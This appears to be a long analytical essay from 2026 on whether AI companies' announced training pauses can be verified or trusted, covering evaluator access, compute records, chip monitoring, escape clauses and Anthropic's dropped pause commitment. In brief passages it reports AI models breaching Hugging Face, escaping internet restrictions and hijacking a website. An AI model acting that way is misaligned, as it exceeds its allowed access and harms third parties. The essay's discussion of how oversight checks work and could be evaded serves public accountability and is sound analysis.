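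Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. So if an employee said that a paused run was still going, Apollo could not report it on that person's word alone, but it could reveal that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

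### Whether evaluators are independent enough

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these would often have to withdraw from an audit.

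The comparison with bank supervisors makes the present arrangement look better than it is. A supervisor has the legal power to examine a bank's books without the bank's consent. METR says that Anthropic did not pay it for its study, apart from giving it free use of Anthropic's models. But one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

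These ties matter more when an evaluator judges whether a model is safe than when it checks whether a large training run began before January. A friendly evaluator might be too generous about safety, and nobody could easily prove it. The question about the training run has a yes or no answer that many Anthropic employees will know, so an evaluator that got it wrong or lied would risk its reputation for a small favour.

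Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, doubts that verification is the right thing to ask for yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and that evaluators should instead produce and publish much more evidence. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but could check their reasoning. This is a good objection to certifying that a company is being careful, but a company's claim that it is delaying pretraining is more precise than most, provided it specifies which run it means.

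### Records of computing and power

The records a company keeps of which jobs run on which chips could confirm a pause, if they are complete. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their computing, gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures, and says that outside evaluators should monitor such figures. Each activity's total share of computing cannot confirm a pause, because a company could start a new training run while scaling down an old one and report no change.

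Checking that the list of computing jobs is complete is easier than one might expect. Companies that rent out data centres know how many chips each customer has, and electricity suppliers know how much power each site uses. If the listed jobs account for nearly all the chips, few are left for a secret training run.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 500,000 chips and its next pretraining run needs 100,000 of them for 90 days. An evaluator can account for 97% of the chips throughout a six-week pause. The other 15,000 could do 630,000 chip-days of work in that time, or 7% of the run. The company could have secretly made about six days' progress on the run, but it could not have continued at full speed.

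This calculation assumes that the company labels its jobs accurately. An evaluator would have to inspect some of the largest ones, since a pretraining run labelled "experiments" would otherwise go undetected. The job records would also reveal the company's research plans, and Anthropic considers information about its computing and training commercially sensitive. It may therefore show evaluators the full list but publish only the result.

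### Monitoring chips and data centres

Some researchers want to make this kind of check depend less on a company's own records. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that could report how much computing a training run used, where the chips were, and how the company connected them. A secret key built into each chip would sign the report, so the company could not easily alter it.

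Other proposals would put devices on the cables between chips. Chips in a large pretraining run constantly exchange data, so a device that records or limits the traffic could reveal such a run without reading the data itself. An inspector could also ask for a company's saved copies of a model and rerun a random stretch of the training. If the result matched the next saved copy, the company probably described the work truthfully.

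Such devices could matter more for an agreement between the United States and China than for a pause by one company, because rivals who would never admit each other's inspectors might accept them. But someone with physical control of a chip can try to tamper with it, and a monitor cannot count chips that nobody has declared. O'Gara and colleagues emphasise that much research remains, so a sceptic who wants to check Anthropic's delay before it ends in January will have to rely on people and ordinary records.

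### What insiders can reveal

One LessWrong commenter expected whistleblowers to expose a fake pause. Hundreds of people might notice a large secret training run, and some of them joined Anthropic because they care about safety. But if Anthropic had always planned to start training in January and described the gap as a delay, only the few employees who knew the original schedule could tell.

Another commenter thought that Amodei would not fake a pause now, because he would lose trust for very little gain, but might fake one in the last few months before AI surpasses humans. If that is right, whistleblowers would matter most in those months, but speaking up would also be hardest then because the company would be at its most secretive.

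A dispute at OpenAI shows some of the risks employees face. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

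The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and even a well-meaning researcher can mishandle them. But anyone who revealed that a pause was fake would have to disclose which training runs were under way, which is sensitive information. Employees who believe OpenAI's account now have more reason to keep quiet, because they have learned that they can be fired for sharing such information in the wrong way, and those who believe the researchers' account have even more reason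 to keep quiet.

Silence is less reassuring when employees are afraid to speak up. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a pause is fake, and an 80% chance that someone would expose a fake one within six weeks. If nobody speaks up in that time, the observer should lower the estimated chance of a fake to about 8%. If frightened employees would expose a fake pause only 30% of the time, the same silence lowers that estimate only to about 23%.

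Employees can also report a lie outside the company. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so a serious lie about its training schedule might count as securities fraud. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. But an employee would have to be confident that the lie mattered to investors, and Anthropic's shares rose when it announced the delay.

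### The least that would confirm a six-week delay

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". The two go together, because a delay is much easier to verify if the company had fixed its schedule in advance. A sceptic who wanted to confirm Anthropic's delay would not need to see its code or judge how dangerous its models are, but would need an evaluator to have at least:

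- a definition of the delayed run, including how much computing a job may use before it counts as having started;
- internal plans, written before Anthropic decided on the delay, that show when the run was due to begin;
- a list of the large jobs on all the company's chips from the planned start until the real one, including rented chips, with the right to inspect any job;
- the right to publish whether the run was due in November and whether it began before January, without the company's approval.

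The old plans are the hardest to replace if nobody has kept a trustworthy copy, because a company could write a false schedule afterwards. It can guard against this suspicion in future by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each schedule when adopting it. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the document. It reveals nothing about the contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes a word. The company could later show the schedule to an evaluator, who would check it against the code.

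A dishonest company could still put falsely early dates in its schedules so that it could announce delays later. An evaluator could catch this by comparing several schedules with what happened, but that would take longer than one pause. For the November delay, METR's staff had employee-like access more than six weeks before the announcement, and some may have seen the training plans while the start date was still in November.

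## Conditions, end dates and withdrawn promises

What Anthropic does in February depends on what it has promised, what would release it from the promise, and who decides whether it is released. An evaluator could not predict the company's actions just by confirming the details of its six-week delay.

### What releases the speaker

If an act of restraint is already under way when it is announced, outsiders may be able to check it. For example, Eadicicco reported a pause in Anthropic's general releases, and any customer can see whether a new model goes on sale. A promise concerns future conduct, so there is nothing to check on the day it is announced.

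An unconditional promise holds whatever anyone else does. A reciprocal promise holds unless another party does a specified thing. The Soviet promise of 1958, for example, was to lapse if the other powers kept testing. A self-judged promise holds until the speaker is satisfied. OpenAI made one in September, when it stopped work until it had confirmed that it had closed a security gap.

A sceptic can answer an unconditional promise by saying that the speaker won't keep it, and most people will agree if the promise is to stop indefinitely while rivals carry on. If the promise is reciprocal, sceptics usually say that the speaker expects its rival to carry on, which would release it from the promise. If the speaker judges for itself when its condition is met, they can say that it will declare the condition met whenever that is convenient. This last objection is the hardest to rebut, because outsiders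 can't tell whether a company resumed because its safeguards were ready or because a competitor was about to overtake it.

A fixed end date removes that argument, but rivals then know exactly how long they have. An open-ended pause can last as long as the problem does, but it can also end after a week without anyone breaking a promise. Anthropic's delay has a minimum of six weeks and may be extended, but outsiders can hold the company only to the minimum.

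### When an escape clause helps

An escape clause excuses the speaker from keeping a promise in some cases. If nobody expected the speaker to keep it in those cases anyway, the clause weakens the promise very little.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's rival has an 80% chance of carrying on. The company has a 90% chance of keeping a promise to pause if the rival pauses too, but only a 10% chance if the rival carries on. If the promise is unconditional, the company pauses 26% of the time and breaks its word 74% of the time. If a clause releases the company when the rival carries on, and the company always uses it, the company pauses 18% of the time and breaks its word only 2% of the time.

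The clause lowers restraint by eight percentage points, but the company will very probably keep its word. Observers also learn much more from a breach, because a company that continues after its rival has stopped has no excuse. The rival may also become more likely to pause, because its own pause keeps the company's promise in force.

The result is very different for a company that really would hold back alone. If it would keep the unconditional promise 60% of the time when the rival carried on, that promise would produce a pause 66% of the time. The clause would still cut this to 18%.

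A clause does the least damage when outsiders can see whether its trigger has occurred, the speaker cannot bring the trigger about, and the trigger is not already scheduled. The Soviet clause's trigger was already scheduled. A duty to give notice before resuming also helps, and it places almost no burden on an honest party. Eisenhower promised such notice when the American pledge lapsed at the end of 1959, whereas OpenAI took about three weeks to disclose that it had resumed training in October.

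### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more dangerous. The company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). The word "implicitly" leaves some room to argue about how firm this was, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, describes it as a commitment to pause.

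Anthropic loosened details of the policy before it gave up the commitment. In October 2024 it restated its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That month it also admitted a few small lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late, and the admission is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. A footnote in the 2024 version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk.

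In May 2025 Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the requirements for its third level of security, the same month it first put that level into effect. It said the main danger at this level came from many users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. That may be right, but a company that changes a standard in the month it first has to meet it will look as if it could not meet the old one.

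The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps this wording. Firstpost quoted the company's confirmation that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause the scaling" of new models when development outpaced its safety measures.

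Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
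- One company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards by itself. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic adds in the policy that if careful developers stop and others do not, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

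Ambiguous tests are a poor reason to drop a promise to pause, since a company that cannot tell whether it has crossed a threshold can act as though it has, as Anthropic says it did. The argument about safeguards is more serious, but it also supports much of the critics' case. A promise to pause if safeguards lag matters most when adequate safeguards are unattainable, so Anthropic withdrew its promise because it foresaw that keeping it might mean a very long pause.

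In Anthropic's favour, it made the change openly and before reaching the levels concerned. It could have kept the promise on paper while defining the higher levels so loosely that any model would pass. Anthropic says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Semafor reported that one of Anthropic's board members used the same image to describe what the new policy was meant to avoid.

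### What Anthropic still promises

In an appendix to its current policy, Anthropic makes two promises to delay development, both for models it calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks set to accelerate further.

Under the first promise, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

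Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic rewrote its policy because it thought that situation likely, and Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are only a few months apart suggests that the race is already close. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such a race. It added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which is true of any company and does not commit it to pausing.

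Both promises are also self-judged. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which is close to the policy's threshold, although METR used a different baseline. Anthropic decides whether it has crossed that threshold. In July it specified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

### OpenAI's promise and its first test

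OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025, the updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this rule with a requirement to "halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified which safeguards and security controls would be good enough for that level.

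The same document contains an escape clause about competitors. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

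This is one of the better escape clauses because a rival's public release triggers it and OpenAI cannot use it without saying so. Its weakness is that if every company had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer. The condition about overall risk might prevent that, but OpenAI decides whether it is met.

The first test of OpenAI's promise to halt came on 7 August 2026, when the company warned that its model Astra might be Critical. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its stronger security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. Two days later it released Astra with added protections, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

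It is hard to argue that OpenAI broke its promise. In August it had not yet found the model to be Critical, and the promise lasted only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. The framework also seems to have had some effect, since the company stopped work and published a finding likely to alarm customers and regulators. But OpenAI chose the threshold, applied it, wrote the safeguards that would end the halt, and judged them adequate. The Michael Dukakis Institute thought the company had "disclosed unusually well", but pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could say how its "Critical" compared with another developer's rating.

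In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August, eleven days after its warning about Astra, OpenAI was still planning the update.

### How companies kept their Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, jointly promised that each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and set thresholds for risks it considered intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

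By March 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, though Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft. xAI promised a revised version within three months, missed the deadline, and published it in August. That month, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety testing. Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments.

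Outsiders could easily check the publication deadline, and eight of the twenty signatories missed it. The promise not to develop dangerous models was far more important, but nobody could judge whether a company had kept it, because each company chose its own thresholds. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is hard to reconcile with that promise, which made no exception for companies whose competitors were careless.

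### "We would stop"

In the November essay, Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, and he attaches no condition about competitors, although Anthropic had refused in February to bind itself alone. In June it had warned that unilateral slowdowns could backfire if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026).

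These positions are consistent if one takes the condition literally. Anthropic justifies staying in the race by arguing that careful developers make the outcome safer. If nobody could build AI safely, however careful they were, that argument would fail, and it would no longer matter who was ahead.

Read this way, though, the promise covers very little. Anthropic is much more likely to find that safe AI is harder than it thought than to find that it is impossible. Amodei does not say what the company would do if it put the chance of disaster at 10%, and he names no test or evidence that would change his mind. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Amodei has to believe competence and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. A company would probably be slow to abandon a belief that its whole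 business depends on.

### What a withdrawn promise does to the next one

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be steadfast, keeping expensive promises 90% of the time, or changeable, keeping them 20% of the time. The observer then gives the company's first promise a 55% chance of being kept. If the company withdraws it, the chance that the company is steadfast falls from 50% to about 11%, and the chance that it will keep a second promise of the same kind falls to about 28%. These figures are invented, but they show how one withdrawal can roughly halve an observer's confidence in the next promise.

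The loss should be smaller if the next promise is of a different kind. Anthropic withdrew a promise that could have held it back for years while its competitors went ahead. That is weak evidence of whether it will keep a promise to wait six weeks. It is somewhat stronger evidence of whether it will keep to the 14-day waiting period, because Anthropic would have to repeat that wait with every major model while its competitors might not wait at all.

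Both pauses Anthropic disclosed in 2026 came after it had dropped its commitment to pause, so a company can hold back without having promised to. A sceptic can reply that Anthropic chose when to pause both times, whereas people wanted the old promise to make it stop even when stopping would hurt it most.

Other companies' promises may weaken too. Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top", and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Anthropic and OpenAI had already left themselves room to lower their safeguards if a competitor was careless, Anthropic in its 2024 footnote and OpenAI in its April 2025 clause. But Anthropic's rewrite probably did more damage than either of those provisions, because it dropped the promise to pause.

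### What could bind a company more firmly

Law is the most obvious way to stop a company from releasing itself from a promise. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

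Both companies also keep separate documents for their legal duties. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* in addition to its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The law may therefore not cover a promise to pause that appears only in the voluntary document.

Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed, and says complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability is not enough without regulation. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

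A contract could work without new legislation. A company might deposit money with a third party and lose it by resuming early, or give up its rented chips for the length of the pause. But it would be hard to find someone with a reason to enforce the terms. Customers would usually rather have the new model, and rivals that agreed by contract to slow down could face antitrust claims.

Board rules are easier to adopt but weaker. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. The trust cannot veto changes. However, both the trust and the board must approve a risk report if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already impose.

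Anthropic may publish a new version of the policy on the day it takes effect. Requiring a six-month delay before any weakening takes effect would be a modest change, but it would prevent the company from dropping a promise just as it began to bind. OpenAI's leadership can reject its safety advisers' recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

The November promises lack even this protection. On 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current, and that version mentions neither the training delay nor the 14-day waiting period. Amodei writes that the company hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time. Until it does, he could drop the waiting period without asking the board to change the policy.

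A company can also set itself a public test in advance. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. The target date was 1 January 2027. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reported reaching the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic graded the result itself, but it had fixed the comparison and the date beforehand, so it could not easily have redefined success.

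Anthropic wanted to reach that goal anyway. It would find a test that could force it to stop harder to accept, and harder to write, given the trouble it had with its biology thresholds. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anyone can check whether it meets that date, which falls within days of the earliest end of the training delay.

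OpenAI has proposed a shared test in which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going past each of a series of agreed capability limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to do to pass. If the companies settle those details only after seeing how their next models perform, they can choose a limit that stops none of them.

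## Whether self-interest discredits a pause

Some critics object to the motive for a pause, so firmer promises and better inspection would not satisfy them. They think AI companies announce restraint because looking careful is good for business, and some said so before either company had paused anything. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

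### Three different accusations

Safety-washing is a false claim of restraint. For example, a company might announce that it is delaying a training run until January when the run was always due to start then.

Positioning is real restraint that a company advertises because it profits from the reputation. Amodei describes something close to this as Anthropic's strategy. In his November essay, he writes that many recruits joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. A company cannot recruit this way for long with a practice that doesn't exist, because its recruits would soon find out.

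Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or its leading firms, shapes rules for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. The best evidence of whether a company is attempting this is the text of its proposed rules, which shows what they would do and to whom. A pause matters only indirectly, because legislators may listen more readily to a company that has paused.

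A company that hopes to write the rules for its industry has a reason to really stop when it announces a pause, because it would lose influence if somebody exposed the pause as fake. Accusations of safety-washing and regulatory capture are therefore less compatible than they seem, though people often make both at once.

### The sceptic's argument

The accusations rest on roughly the same reasoning:

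1. The company gains from announcing a pause.
2. It would have acted the same way if its models were not dangerous.
3. So the announcement is no evidence that the models are dangerous, or that the company is holding back.

A company's gain from a pause does little by itself to discredit the pause. A roofer who reports a leak gains from the repair, but the roof may still leak. The argument from self-interest also depends on the claim that the company would have paused even if there were no danger. If that claim is true, observers can learn nothing about danger from the pause.

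A company that stops training only to win praise is still holding back, unless it had nothing to give up. That could happen if, for example, it was between training runs or had no chips to spare.

### What the companies stood to gain

Critics named five main advantages in 2026, including a better share offering. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he is "not worried enough to delay going public".

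*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. The delay meant giving up a chance to raise a great deal of money, at least for a time. But Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI commercially, and a company in second place may have other reasons to wait. Karpf also trusts Amodei's sincerity more than Altman's, even though Altman put off a share offering. The timing of an offering is probably weak evidence either way.

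A wish to raise the share price by appearing cautious explains Anthropic's November delay particularly badly. With that motive, the company would have announced the delay before selling the shares, but it did so 11 days afterwards. A suspicious investor could ask whether it had withheld bad news until it had the money. Amodei says only that the decision was recent. ABC News reported that the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, so the delay did not turn out to be bad news for investors. The rumours about encryption may explain part of the rise.

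A pause could also have eased a shortage of computing power. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) mentioned this in August among the explanations a cynic might give, along with a wish to control spending before going public. OpenAI was short of computing power in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT tier. But Siddiqui attributes that shortage to customers using Astra, which OpenAI released only after its two-week summer halt. The shortage might explain the second pause better, since chips not used for training can serve customers.

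EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from the academic news site The Conversation, suggests that a pause could also be an excuse for slower progress. It notes that new high-quality training data is getting harder to find and that data centres are hard to build. This is the least convincing of the five explanations, at least for Anthropic, since METR estimated in the autumn that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

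The prospect of stricter laws gave the companies a much better reason to slow down, since a company could rationally accept a small delay to keep Congress from imposing a large one. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown "that's not on its terms".

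Finally, expensive safety rules might hold back smaller competitors. The Conversation's article makes this point about Chinese companies, as do Chinese critics. American companies had reason to worry about such competitors. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in blind tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that Moonshot also planned to publish the model's weights, so that anyone could run it.

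Anthropic denies wanting rules that favour it. Its co-founder Jack Clark replied to Sacks in 2025 that simple rules, with thresholds protecting startups, could benefit "the entire ecosystem", The Decoder reported. In August 2026 Amodei said the company tried "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune (2026). A threshold protects small startups but not a challenger that has just grown large enough to cross it, which is the kind of competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear.

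### Whether they would have paused anyway

Several of these advantages existed well before the summer of 2026. In October 2025 Sacks was already accusing Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, but neither company announced a pause in training until July 2026. Long-standing motives cannot by themselves explain why the pauses began when they did, whereas the summer's breaches can. Some motives did grow stronger in 2026 as share offerings and elections approached, so the timing weakens the sceptic's case but does not refute it.

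OpenAI's first step in July, cutting off its frontier models' routes to the internet, also fits a concern about danger. A company trying to save computing power would have looked first for the jobs that used the most chips. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold, which fits either explanation.

Even a wholly selfish company might have paused after the Hugging Face breach, because a worse incident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and harsher regulation. A pause for those reasons would still be evidence that the company thought its models were dangerous, though not that it had good character. The danger may be what makes a pause profitable, so sceptics can't assume that self-interest is an alternative to danger.

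The argument is strongest against Anthropic's November delay, which followed no incident and may have fallen in a natural gap between training runs. It is also strong against the first months of the Soviet test halt, which followed a completed series of tests.

The companies' disclosures count against the purely cynical reading. Warning that a model is too powerful can be a boast, but admitting that a model got out of control is poor advertising. OpenAI published an account of its models' attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei wrote in September that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The companies deserve only partial credit, because Hugging Face knew about the breach and could have published it anyway, and the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI's agents became public only in September.

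Employees of the leading companies also raised concerns about the pace of AI. By the end of July, more than 1,200 had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The signers are not fully independent of the companies, since many probably own shares in their employers and Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter. But they had less to gain than the companies did from a rule that hurt competitors.

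A pause can also have selfish motives and good effects, as the American test halt of 1958 did.

### Sacks's challenge

On 12 September Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Late that night, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop". Sacks had left his White House post in March but still chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

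Sacks attached conditions, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He said the companies should stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would override product liability, the law that lets people sue over harmful products. He thought liability and market pressure were enough to discipline them. In a CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he called the fears about AI "a panic".

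Sacks has interests of his own. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* noted that he made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether he was hypocritical to accuse Anthropic of capture, and whether Anthropic was hypocritical to voice fear while raising billions to advance AI. If self-interest were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit the arguments on both sides.

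The later pauses partly met his challenge. OpenAI paused eight days after his post and Anthropic delayed pretraining in November, and neither waited for a law. Anthropic's announcement also came almost four weeks after the midterm elections, which makes it less likely to have been an election-season trick. But OpenAI paused because a model had got past its internet restrictions, so it was fixing a fault more than choosing a slower pace. Anthropic did choose to go slower, although Lifland estimates that the delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

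The companies did not accept the condition that they ask for nothing. On 30 November, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on advanced AI within hours of each other. In *AI leaders beg*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) called it unusual for businesses to plead for limits on competition. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture.

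Strictly speaking, this was consistent with his dare. Sacks had written what he would conclude if the companies did not slow down, but had promised nothing if they did. But anyone who would have held a refusal against the companies has to count a pause in their favour, at least a little. In an invented example, an observer is 80% sure that a company only wants capture, and thinks such a company would stage a modest pause 60% of the time, while a sincere company would pause 80% of the time. A refusal would raise the observer's confidence that the company only wants capture to 89%, and a pause should lower it to 75%. A larger sacrifice should lower it further.

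His objection to an antitrust exemption is weaker than it sounds. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break the law even if they do it for safety. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Sincere companies and a would-be cartel would both ask for an exemption, so the request doesn't distinguish them, but its scope might. Companies that only want to slow training can accept an exemption limited to that, with officials present, while a cartel would also want to discuss prices and customers.

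Amodei's November proposal treats liability differently from the one Sacks attacked. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that his proposal would leave companies open to lawsuits and make federal law "a floor rather than a ceiling". A company that wanted rules mainly to benefit itself would usually ask for a shield against lawsuits and a single national standard that overrode stricter state laws.

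Refusing to pause while rivals continued would not have proved bad faith either. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined a company that thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well if the company leads the race, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. By the company's own estimate, pausing alone would make the world less safe. The weakness of this defence is that any company can use it, since each can believe it is more careful than its rivals.

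### Two withheld models that critics called marketing

Critics had made the same complaint when companies withheld models they described as dangerous. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but released only a much smaller version. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. Amodei and Clark both worked at OpenAI at the time.

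Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2 and was withholding the full model to get attention. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2, so it lost no sales by holding the model back. Within a month it had set up a for-profit arm to attract investors. It then released larger versions in stages. In August two students at Brown University made their own version of the full model using about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released its full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

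The critics were largely right about GPT-2 itself. But OpenAI had also presented the staged release as an experiment in how researchers should handle more powerful future models, and its concern about those was better founded. In 2024, OpenAI reported that covert influence campaigns linked to Russia, China and Iran had used its newer models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience from them. OpenAI had identified a real kind of misuse several years early but probably overestimated how much harm it would do.

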